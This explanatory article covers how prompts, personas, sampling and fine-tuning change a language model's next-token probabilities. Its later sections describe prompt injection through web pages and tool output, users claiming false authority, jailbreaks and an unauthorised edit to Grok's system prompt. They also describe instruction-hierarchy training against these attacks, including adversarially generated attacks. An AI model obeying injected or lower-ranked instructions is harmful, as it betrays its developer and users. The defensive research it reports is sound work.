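# Steering a pretrained language model with prompts, personas and fine-tuning

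## What a pretrained model predicts and where its predictions can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Software picks a next piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model, at great expense, to predict an enormous body of text. After that, they mostly adjust it by writing instructions into its input (a prompt), describing a character for its answers to follow (a persona), or training it further on chosen material (fine-tuning). All three methods change the probabilities of the next piece of text.

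### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Before a language model receives text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or sometimes single characters. Most tokenizers learn where to split by byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example that starts with the letters a, b and c and the string abcababc. The most common pair of neighbours is ab, so the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, which the algorithm replaces with e, and the string becomes ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the alphabet has grown from three symbols to five.

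On a large sample of real text, the same procedure gives most common words a single token and splits rare words into several. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. It also says that models, until recently, could not count the r's in "strawberry" because their input was chunks of the word rather than letters. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) lists research that ties the choice of tokenizer to a model's arithmetic, its spelling and its cost in different languages.

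For every token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, exp(z) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

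For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Adding 2 to C's logit alone multiplies both its share before normalization and its odds by e², or about 7.4. Its odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 7.4 to 99. The three shares are now 0.70, 0.29 and 0.074, and dividing them by their sum, 1.064, gives probabilities of about 0.658, 0.273 and 0.069. C has risen from 1% to about 7%, while A and B have each lost about 6% of their original probability, so the ratio between them is unchanged.

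The same addition to a logit can make a likely option nearly certain but leave an unlikely one unlikely. Adding 2 to A's logit also multiplies A's odds by 7.4, which raises its probability from 70% to about 95%. C would need an addition of about 4.6 to reach even odds and about 9.2 to reach 99%.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place:

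p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | context) = p(x₁ | context) × p(x₂ | context, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | context, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a response begins with C, which has a probability of 0.01, and continues with two tokens that have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The response's probability is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.0072, and it rises to 0.05 after the push on C. Every response that starts with C becomes about seven times as likely, even though the probabilities of the later tokens have not changed. Changing the probability of an early token can therefore have a large effect on which responses the model produces.

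A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A 200-token response in which each token has probability 0.9 has a probability below one in a billion, but it may still be typical. The total probability of all responses of some kind, such as all refusals or all answers in French, is therefore more useful to track.

### Pretraining, and everything after it

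A model first learns these probabilities during pretraining. Developers run the network over text such as books, articles, code and forum threads, and adjust its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to Baptista and colleagues, Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

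Predicting text well requires more than knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then starts a worked solution. A network that continues it correctly must have some procedure for long multiplication. Similarly, a network that continues a story well must track what each character believes and wants.

Fine-tuning is further training of the same weights on new material. Post-training is all the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example responses, and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of the model's own outputs when they score well.

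To measure how far one set of probabilities lies from another, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) × log( P(i) / Q(i) )

To compute the KL divergence of P from Q, we divide each token's probability under P by its probability under Q, take the logarithm, and average over all tokens, weighted by P's probabilities. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If Q is the three-token distribution before the push on C and P is the one after it, the divergence is about 0.077 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.042. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

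Pretraining looks for the weights that minimise a KL divergence. In Baptista and colleagues' formulation, this is the divergence between P, the distribution of real text, and Q, the model's distribution. Nobody knows the true probability of every sentence, but training doesn't require it, because the part of the formula that involves only P doesn't depend on the weights. The rest depends on the average log-probability that the model gives to real text, which can be estimated from a sample.

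A fine-tuned model can have a very small KL divergence from the original and still differ greatly in how often it produces rare outputs. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful output from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and lowers all other probabilities in proportion. The harmful output is now ten times as likely, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.0014, a small fraction of the divergence produced by the push on C.

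### How a base model becomes a rudimentary assistant

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is often not its answer. Hewitt, in *Postraining I*, a lecture note for a course at Columbia University, gives the example of asking what year Columbia was founded. The answer, 1754, may well be recoverable from the weights. But on the web such questions often appear in lists of similar questions, so a likely next token is "What", the start of a question about Princeton. Hewitt infers this from what web text looks like and reports no measurement. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025), a study of dialogue in the Pythia family of models, treats the behaviour as well documented.

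A pretrained model will answer a question if the prompt makes an answer the most likely continuation. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* shows how to do this with a question about the capital of France. The prompt has the label "User" before the question and ends with the label "Assistant" after it. This looks like a transcript that breaks off just as an assistant is about to reply, so the most likely continuation is a reply. The model's weights don't change. After the reply, the model would go on to write the user's next question, so the software running it has to stop at the next "User" label.

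A base model can predict any participant's turn in a conversation, including the user's. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses base models to imitate people who talk to chatbots, with prompts that end on the "User" label. For Reddit threads, the prompts end on the name of the person whose comment should come next. The prompts contain only the conversation so far, with no instructions.

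A pair of labels alone doesn't specify what sort of assistant is speaking. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) put fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's request. The assistant behaved helpfully in each, which made a similarly helpful reply the probable continuation. In early 2022, OpenAI trained the role into the weights of InstructGPT, and commercial assistants have relied on post-training since. Post-training kept the dialogue format. Marks and colleagues describe Anthropic's assistants as models that still complete the assistant's turn in a transcript, with post-training making good completions more likely.

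### Four places to intervene

Askell and colleagues changed the context, which is all the text the model receives as input. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare this with changing the weights, as fine-tuning does, and with changing the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between its input and its logits. In activation steering, an engineer adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. People can also intervene after the logits by changing the sampling rule, which the software uses to pick a token from the probabilities.

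All four can raise C's probability from 1% to about 7%, and no one could tell from that probability alone which of them had done it. They differ in what else they change and for how long. A sentence in the context affects only the responses generated while it is present, whereas a change to the weights affects every response to every user, including responses to prompts that no one thought of during training.

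Askell and colleagues distinguish prompting, which gives access to P(X | C), the probability of a text X given a context C, from fine-tuning, which changes P(X) itself. For example, if a model's context contains the numbers from 1 to 63, the likely next token is 64. Training the model on texts that count from 1 to 63 makes it more likely to write out such a list without a prompt.

Ostermann and colleagues also rate the methods by how easy they are to undo, and call fine-tuning hard to reverse, though a developer who kept the old weights can load them again. Removing one effect of fine-tuning while keeping the rest is harder. A prompt is easier to edit in this way because its author can delete a single line, though doing so may change the effects of the other lines.

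The sampling rule is the crudest of the four places and the easiest to understand. The software can always take the most likely token, which in the three-token example is A. It can also draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, either from all the tokens or from only the most likely few. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax, so values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens and values above 1 spread it out. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of C to about 0.02%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to about 7%.

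The sampling rule can also forbid tokens. In constrained decoding, the software excludes every token that would break a formal rule, such as the grammar of a programming language, and chooses among the rest. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the standard ways to control a model, along with prompting, fine-tuning and steering.

### Likelier is not the same as certain

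Prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering act through the logits, and the softmax turns every finite logit into a probability above zero. If token C has a probability of 1%, subtracting 2 from its logit lowers the probability to about 0.14%, and subtracting another 2 lowers it to about 0.02%. Constrained decoding can set the probability to zero, so a developer who excludes C can guarantee that it will not appear. The guarantee covers only that token, and the model can usually express the same meaning with others. No one has a list of every token sequence that amounts to, say, instructions for making a poison.

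How much the remainder matters depends on how often the model runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one bad output in n responses as

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the probability that one particular response goes wrong. If C is the bad output and stands at 1%, the chance of meeting it at least once is about 63% over 100 responses and above 99% over 500. With C at 0.14%, the chance over 500 responses is still about one half. The same sum applies within a single long response that offers many separate occasions to go wrong.

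Public chatbots answer far more than 500 queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, though the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

They also tested this by giving five safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests, none of them reworded to get around the safety training. When they generated one answer per request, taking the most likely token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

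The comparison changes both the number of answers and the sampling rule, so repetition alone may not explain the whole increase. An automatic judge also decided which answers were harmful, and even a very low false-positive rate would add up over 10,000 answers to the same request. Still, the single-answer test missed a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 1.6% on it, but with 10,000 answers per request they reached 63.9% and 74.0%, respectively.

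## How a prompt changes the next-token distribution

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of a prompt as a Bayesian update, a revision of probabilities based on evidence. On this account, a model predicts as if many different processes could have written the text so far, and each token of the prompt makes some of them more probable and others less.

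### Prediction as a mixture

Pretraining text comes from exam papers, recipes, forum arguments, court rulings and countless other sources, and each has its own way of continuing a text. A predictor that doesn't know which source it is reading does best by averaging over all of them, with each source counted according to how probable it is given the text so far:

ξ(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = ∫ P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, τ) × P(τ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) dτ

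Here xₙ is the next token and x₁ … xₙ₋₁ is the text before it, including any prompt. τ (tau) stands for one process that could have produced the text, which Genewein and colleagues call a task. P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, τ) is the probability of the next token if that process is the true source, and P(τ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) is the process's share of the mixture. The integral weights each process's prediction by its share and adds them up to give ξ (xi).

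The shares follow Bayes' rule:

P(τ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ∝ P(x₁ … xₙ₋₁ | τ) × P(τ)

P(τ) is how common the process was in pretraining, and P(x₁ … xₙ₋₁ | τ) is the probability that it would have produced the text so far. The sign ∝ means the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose 90% of the web pages that contain the question about the year of Columbia's founding are lists of quiz questions, where the answer comes next with a probability of 0.1%. The other 10% are question-and-answer pages, where that probability is 60%. The overall probability of the answer is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 6%. Now suppose the labels "User" and "Assistant" are 100 times as likely on a question-and-answer page as on a quiz list. Adding them to the prompt leaves the prediction for each kind of page unchanged, but it changes the shares from 90% and 10% to about 8% and 92%, which raises the probability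 of the answer to about 55%.

Pretraining pushes a network towards these predictions. If real text comes from such a mixture, the KL divergence that pretraining minimises reaches zero only when the network's predictions equal ξ. This argument concerns only the network's outputs, so a network could match ξ without storing a list of processes or computing their shares.

A prompt can supply only tokens that come before the response, but a developer may want to condition on a property of the response itself, such as a story having no violence. To do that exactly, the developer would have to generate many stories and discard the violent ones. A prompt that asks for a non-violent story instead conditions the model on the request, and some stories that follow such requests will still contain violence.

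### Prompting a coin predictor

No one can write down the mixture behind real text, so Genewein and colleagues test their account on coin tosses. Each training sequence comes from a coin with its own bias, meaning its probability of landing on 1 rather than 0, and all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Here τ is the bias, and the integral reduces to a simple formula, the Laplace predictor:

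probability of a 1 = (ones so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

Suppose we want this predictor to behave as though the coin had a bias of 0.2, and we can put six tosses of our choice in front of the real ones. There are 64 such prefixes, but only the number of ones matters, so they give seven different predictions, from 0.125 to 0.875. Six zeros give 0.125 and five zeros with a single one give 0.25, so no prefix of six tosses gives 0.2.

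A prefix of three zeros gives a prediction of exactly 0.2, because (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) is 1/5. If the first real toss is a 1, the prediction rises to 2/6, or 0.33, whereas a predictor fixed at a bias of 0.2 would stay at 0.2. With a longer prefix, each new toss changes the prediction less. After 98 tosses with 19 ones, the prediction is again 0.2, but one more 1 raises it only to about 0.208. A long enough prefix can bring the predictor as close as we like to any single bias.

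A mixed target is harder, such as a coin picked at random from two, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and then tossed repeatedly. The correct prediction starts at 0.5 and moves towards 0.2 or 0.8 as the tosses show which coin is in use. After ten ones, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are over a million to one, and the correct prediction is just below 0.8, which it can never exceed because neither coin has a higher bias. The predictor trained on coins of every bias gives 11/12, or about 0.92, because it still gives some weight to biases of 0.9 and above.

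We could try to reduce the overshoot with a balanced prefix of three ones and three zeros. After ten real ones, the prediction is then 14/18, or 0.78, which is about right. But the predictor now adjusts too slowly at the start, giving only 0.56 after one real 1, when the correct prediction is 0.68. The overshoot also returns, and after thirty real ones the prediction is 0.89.

No other prefix solves the problem. The shares of the different biases form a curve over the range from 0 to 1, and matching the two-coin target requires one peak at 0.2 and another at 0.8. The predictor starts with a flat curve, and every sequence of tosses turns it into a curve with a single peak.

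### Soft prompts and weight tuning on the same coins

An ordinary prompt, which researchers call a hard prompt, consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary. The network first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. A soft prompt replaces these embeddings with vectors chosen by training, which need not match any word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put such vectors in front of the input and kept the model fixed. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained vectors for every layer as well as the input, and found that performance dropped significantly when they tuned only those at the input.

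For their coin experiments, Genewein and colleagues pretrained two small networks on sequences of 100 tosses. One was a transformer with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. They adapted each network to a target using sequences of 50 tosses and tested it on 2,048 sequences of 200 tosses. They measured regret, the amount by which a network's total log loss (the sum of the negative log-probabilities it gave to the actual tosses) exceeds that of a predictor that knows the coin's bias.

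One study compared four kinds of prefix, each six positions long, with five ways of tuning the weights. For hard prompts, it tested all 64 possible sequences. The soft prompt had 768 adjustable numbers, in six vectors of 128. Weight tuning ranged from training only the input layer to training the whole network, and included LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weight matrices.

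When the target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2, the soft prompt was the only prefix that matched the best possible predictor. Most ways of tuning the weights also did very well. When the target was the two-coin mixture, none of the prefixes matched the best predictor. The soft prompt improved on the untuned network, but even extending it to 25 vectors was not enough. Training all the weights did match the best predictor, as did LoRA on the transformer.

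The formula explains why the hard prompts failed, but not why the soft prompt succeeded on the single coin. The soft prompt's vectors don't correspond to any sequence of tosses, so they can't count as evidence about the bias. They work by pushing the network's activations into a useful state. Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts on a transformer with random weights. Six tuned vectors brought it close to the best possible predictor for coins of random bias, though its predictions got rapidly worse beyond the 50 tosses used for tuning. On an untrained LSTM, soft prompts had very little effect.

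### Mixed targets and new tasks

Genewein and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to prompt even an ideal predictor optimally when the target is a mixture of tasks, as with the two coins, but they give exceptions. If the pretraining coins had only two biases, 1/3 and 2/3, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both equally probable, and the prompted predictor would be a true mixture. A prompt could also work as a program that specifies the desired mixture, provided that the pretraining distribution included processes that interpret prompts this way, though they call this construction artificial. Still, a written instruction such as "pick one of these two characters at random and stay with it" is closer to a program than to a series of tosses, so the coin result doesn't settle whether a large language model can be prompted to produce a mixture.

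Optimal prompting may also fail when the target is substantially new, meaning that it requires behaviour unlike that of any process in the pretraining mixture. A coin bias that never came up in training isn't new in this sense, because the Laplace formula handles it like any other. A coin that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 is new to a predictor trained on independent tosses. The predictor uses only the number of ones, so its prediction stays near 0.5 however long the alternation continues, and no prefix can make it predict the pattern. It is much harder to say which tasks are new to a large language model, because no one has a list of the processes behind its pretraining data.

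### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reach a similar limit by looking inside the transformer. In an attention layer, each position in the text collects information from other positions. A softmax determines how much it takes from each, so its attention always adds up to 1. A prefix adds more positions to this sum. It takes some of the attention for itself and scales down the rest by a common factor:

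new attention from i to j = old attention from i to j × (1 − attention from i to the prefix)

A prefix can reduce the attention a word gives to other words, but it cannot change the ratios between those amounts. Suppose "tomato" gives 0.6 of its attention to "salad" and 0.2 to "red". If a prefix takes half the total, these fall to 0.3 and 0.1, so "salad" still gets three times as much as "red". The prefix also adds its own vector to the layer's output. If the prefix has one position, the vector's direction is the same for every input, and only its size varies. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that determine the attention, so it has neither restriction.

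Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning succeeded. With a tuned prefix, the network still attended to the smallest numbers first, and its output was unsorted.

The equation assumes that the layer's inputs stay the same. In a deep network, a prefix shifts the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input, so attention in later layers can change. An early version of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* claimed that prefixes cannot learn tasks that require new attention patterns. The version published in 2024 says that prefixes may be unable to learn such tasks, and adds that they can combine skills from pretraining to solve some new but similar tasks.

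Within these limits, soft prompts can elicit far more completions than hard prompts of the same length. A one-token hard prompt has only as many possible values as the vocabulary has tokens. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens, they got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively.

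### Theorems about hard prompts

Several proofs show that prompting is universal, meaning that a suitable prompt can make a transformer approximate any function from some broad class. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that seems to conflict with this. For some sets of queries, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers by putting the same hard prompt in front of every query. For any transformer, there are some answers for which no prompt brings the loss below a given threshold, as long as the prompt's length is at most a polynomial function of the length of the answers.

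The proof uses two queries. As the prompt gets longer, each query makes up a smaller part of the text and has less influence on the output. With a long enough prompt, the transformer gives nearly the same probabilities after both queries, so it can't give a different answer to each with high confidence.

The theorem doesn't contradict the universality proofs because their assumptions differ. Some of the proofs concern soft prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover. Others use a transformer built for the purpose, such as one designed to carry out any computation its prompt specifies. Yu and colleagues themselves prove that someone who knows the queries in advance can build a transformer that a hard prompt can steer to any answers up to a fixed maximum length.

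Such constructions can be very far from real models. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that one construction needs a prefix of size greater than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two input-output pairs. They also prove that the number of pairs any transformer can reliably learn from a prefix grows at most in proportion to the prefix's length, even if the prefix is a soft prompt.

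Yu and colleagues also show that a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the answer's average log-probability per token. Such a prompt can still affect an entire essay. "Answer in French" mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and once the essay has begun in French, its earlier words are enough to make French words likely, with or without the instruction. The prompt can therefore make the whole essay hundreds of times more probable and still have little effect on the average over thousands of tokens.

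Even when a good prompt exists, it may be difficult to find. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best hard prompt of polynomial length is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. In practice, people and search programs try many prompts and keep one that works well.

### How much wording and examples change the answers

Anyone who relies on a single prompt also needs to know how much different wording would change the results. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on mathematics and general knowledge questions, with an average of about 20 rewordings per question. One question asked for the total thickness of four books (188 mm). Microsoft's Phi-4 answered correctly when the question was very polite and when it was set in an artist's studio. When the rewording broke the question into a series of smaller ones, Phi-4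 replied that it didn't have enough information.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 93.4% in the original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording and only 38.2% in all of them. The 38.2% figure is compatible with high accuracy on a typical rewording, because a model that had a 95% chance of solving each rewording, independently of the others, would solve all 20 versions of only about 36% of problems. Language models wrote the rewordings, checked them and marked the answers. When Thakur and colleagues used other models for these tasks, the share of questions that models answered correctly in the original wording but wrongly in some rewording fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%. They did not measure how well the automatic checks agreed with human judgment.

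*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separates different kinds of change. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or newlines | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
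| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and odd spacing hurt all of these models, but paraphrases did little harm to any except GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that its standardised language may have made the questions easier. Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points to the most harmful word-level changes without it and 2.38 points with it.

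The team also estimates that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variation in whether a model answers correctly. This figure is an upper bound because they ran each prompt only once, so it includes any randomness in the sampling.

Carefully paraphrasing a prompt may not measurably change a model's choices. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), researchers asked models whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. They had 285 prompts rewritten and kept the 262 that passed strict checks on meaning. Across four models, the paraphrases caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices.

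Open-ended writing can be more sensitive to the prompt's wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores models on the structural novelty of their writing. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases, the largest change of any model tested.

Some earlier models varied much more with the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and cites a gap of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. For Llama-2-70B-chat, scores on the best and worst prompts differed by 45 points.

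Many prompts also contain worked examples, and users have to decide how many to include and in what order. The order of the tosses makes no difference to the coin predictor, and each additional toss matters less than the one before. Language models are less regular, and Romanou and colleagues cite several studies in which reordering the examples changed accuracy.

In their own tests, adding a few examples to the prompt made the ranking of six open-weight models more stable. After the team added quotation marks or newlines, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63 to 0.67 without examples and 0.73 with them (1 would mean an identical order). But examples did not reliably protect accuracy, and padding still lowered performance by as much as 27% when they were included.

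### Applying the Bayesian account to large models

Genewein and colleagues do not claim that the Bayesian account explains everything large models do with a prompt. They write that a real model may depart from the Bayesian ideal because of limited data, limited network capacity, imperfect training or inputs unlike the training data. They expect models to come closer to the ideal as they improve, and cite work arguing that natural language has the statistical properties that lead networks to learn Bayesian prediction.

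Even an ideal predictor could be sensitive to wording. If web pages full of typos also contain more wrong answers, a good predictor of web text should give the right answer a lower probability after a question full of typos. A user who wants the right answer would still call this a fault. A few stray quotation marks seem to reveal little about the answer to a multiple-choice question, yet padding of this kind lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by more than 20 points. Such prompts may be unlike anything in the training data, which is one of the paper's exceptions.

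Because of these exceptions and the unknown mix of processes in pretraining, the account can accommodate almost any result from a large model. With coins, the researchers could calculate ξ and check the network against it. No one can calculate ξ for the text of the web, so a change in accuracy after a rewording could be either a correct update or an error. Reordering the examples has the same problem. Order shouldn't matter if the examples are independent, but real documents often put examples in a meaningful order, for instance from easy to hard, and a predictor of real text should take that into account.

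The wording studies also mostly test post-trained models, which have learned to treat some text, such as a system prompt, as instructions. The argument that training leads to ξ applies to base models, and post-training may move a model away from ξ.

The claim that better models come closer to the ideal is easier to compare with data, but the evidence is thin. In Romanou and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 70B lost about half as many points as the 8B version from padding (10.5 against 21.6), but almost as many from word-level changes (7.1 against 9.4). We would expect this if typos carry some information about the text and padding carries very little. The Qwen 3 models don't fit the pattern. With padding, the 4B model lost 7.2 points, the 8B model 16.5 and the 32B model 5.4.

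## System prompts and which instruction the model follows

A chatbot's developer usually gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which might set a role, a tone and a list of topics to avoid. The system prompt is placed before every conversation, so editing it changes the chatbot's behaviour for all users at once without changing the weights. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

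A chatbot also receives instructions from users and from the web pages and emails it reads. When these conflict with the system prompt, which instruction the model follows depends mostly on how the developer trained it and partly on how the instructions are worded.

### How a system prompt reaches the model

Software called a chat template combines separate messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every message has a role, traditionally system, user or assistant, which the template marks by wrapping the message in special tokens. The sequence ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just as a base model's prompt can end with the label "Assistant".

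Each model family has its own role markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tests their influence by changing only the role assigned to a text. It reports that the role affects whether models explicitly flag an error in the text.

A standard transformer processes system tokens with the same weights as all other tokens, and nothing in its design makes it follow them. On the Bayesian account, the system prompt is evidence about how the text will continue, and so is a later message that contradicts it. The model learns to follow instructions between the system markers during post-training, from examples in which the assistant does so.

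Such examples can also teach the wrong rule. A system prompt normally comes first, so a model can learn to obey whatever is closest to the beginning of the text and pay little attention to the markers. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) finds this shortcut in Llama and Gemma models and reduces it by adding a gap between the position numbers of the system prompt's tokens and those of the user's message. If the system prompt ends at position 100 and the gap is 500, the user's message starts at position 601. The order of tokens within each message stays the same. Fine-tuning with these numbers gives the model a clearer signal of where the system prompt ends.

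### Training a model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an explicit ranking, with system messages at the top, user messages below them and the output of tools, such as web searches, at the bottom. They compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. A model might obey a user who claimed new authority, or a command addressed to it in a web page (a prompt injection).

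The team trained the model on two kinds of examples. For instructions that agree, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to respond as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.

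In some tasks, such as translation, the model should not follow any instructions in the user's text. To create training examples for these tasks, the team gave a model an extra system message telling it to treat such instructions as part of the data. They kept the responses that ignored the injected instructions, then trained the model on them without the extra message.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safety training, improved by more than 30%, even though the hierarchy examples didn't include any jailbreaks. However, the model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

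They also tried stating the ranking in a system message. Training worked much better, though using both sometimes gave the best results. Stating the ranking in a system message works only to the extent that the model already prioritizes system messages.

OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule in terms of sets of acceptable responses:

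Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ have at least one response in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, with roles numbered from the top of the ranking. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers. A student asks for just the solution to an equation. No response satisfies both instructions, so the tutor follows the developer's and offers a hint. If the student asks for an explanation in Spanish, the sets overlap and the tutor should follow both instructions.

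This rule discards too much when it is applied to whole messages. A student who asks for "just the answer, in Spanish" should still get the hint in Spanish, but the rule would discard the whole request because part of it conflicts with the developer's instruction. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting every message into single instructions. One program marks the pairs that contradict each other, and another selects the best set without contradictions, weighting system instructions so heavily that one outweighs any number of user instructions. The selected set can guide the response directly or help to produce examples for fine-tuning. The paper focuses on everyday conflicts, such as a system prompt that requires JSON and a user who wants plain text.

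### Practising on conflicts

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as a rule to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a short script that checks the response. A second language model writes the conflicting message. It tests a draft on the model in training and revises it based on the result, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Other tasks penalise the model for refusing requests that only look forbidden.

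Across 16 tests, average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's announcement lists both under the heading "No capability regressions", but the paper more accurately calls them slight regressions.

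In another approach, *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses the system prompt to ask the model to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before answering, and rewards answers that get this relationship right.

Which conflicts a model is trained on also matters. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish goals, which say what to do, from constraints, which limit how to do it. They found no conflicts between two goals in the training sets of OpenAI and Nvidia, so they built 9,544. In one, the system message contains an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user asks the model to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response is the user's message in tags, so the model has to treat the lower-ranking message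 as text to work on, even though it is phrased as a command.

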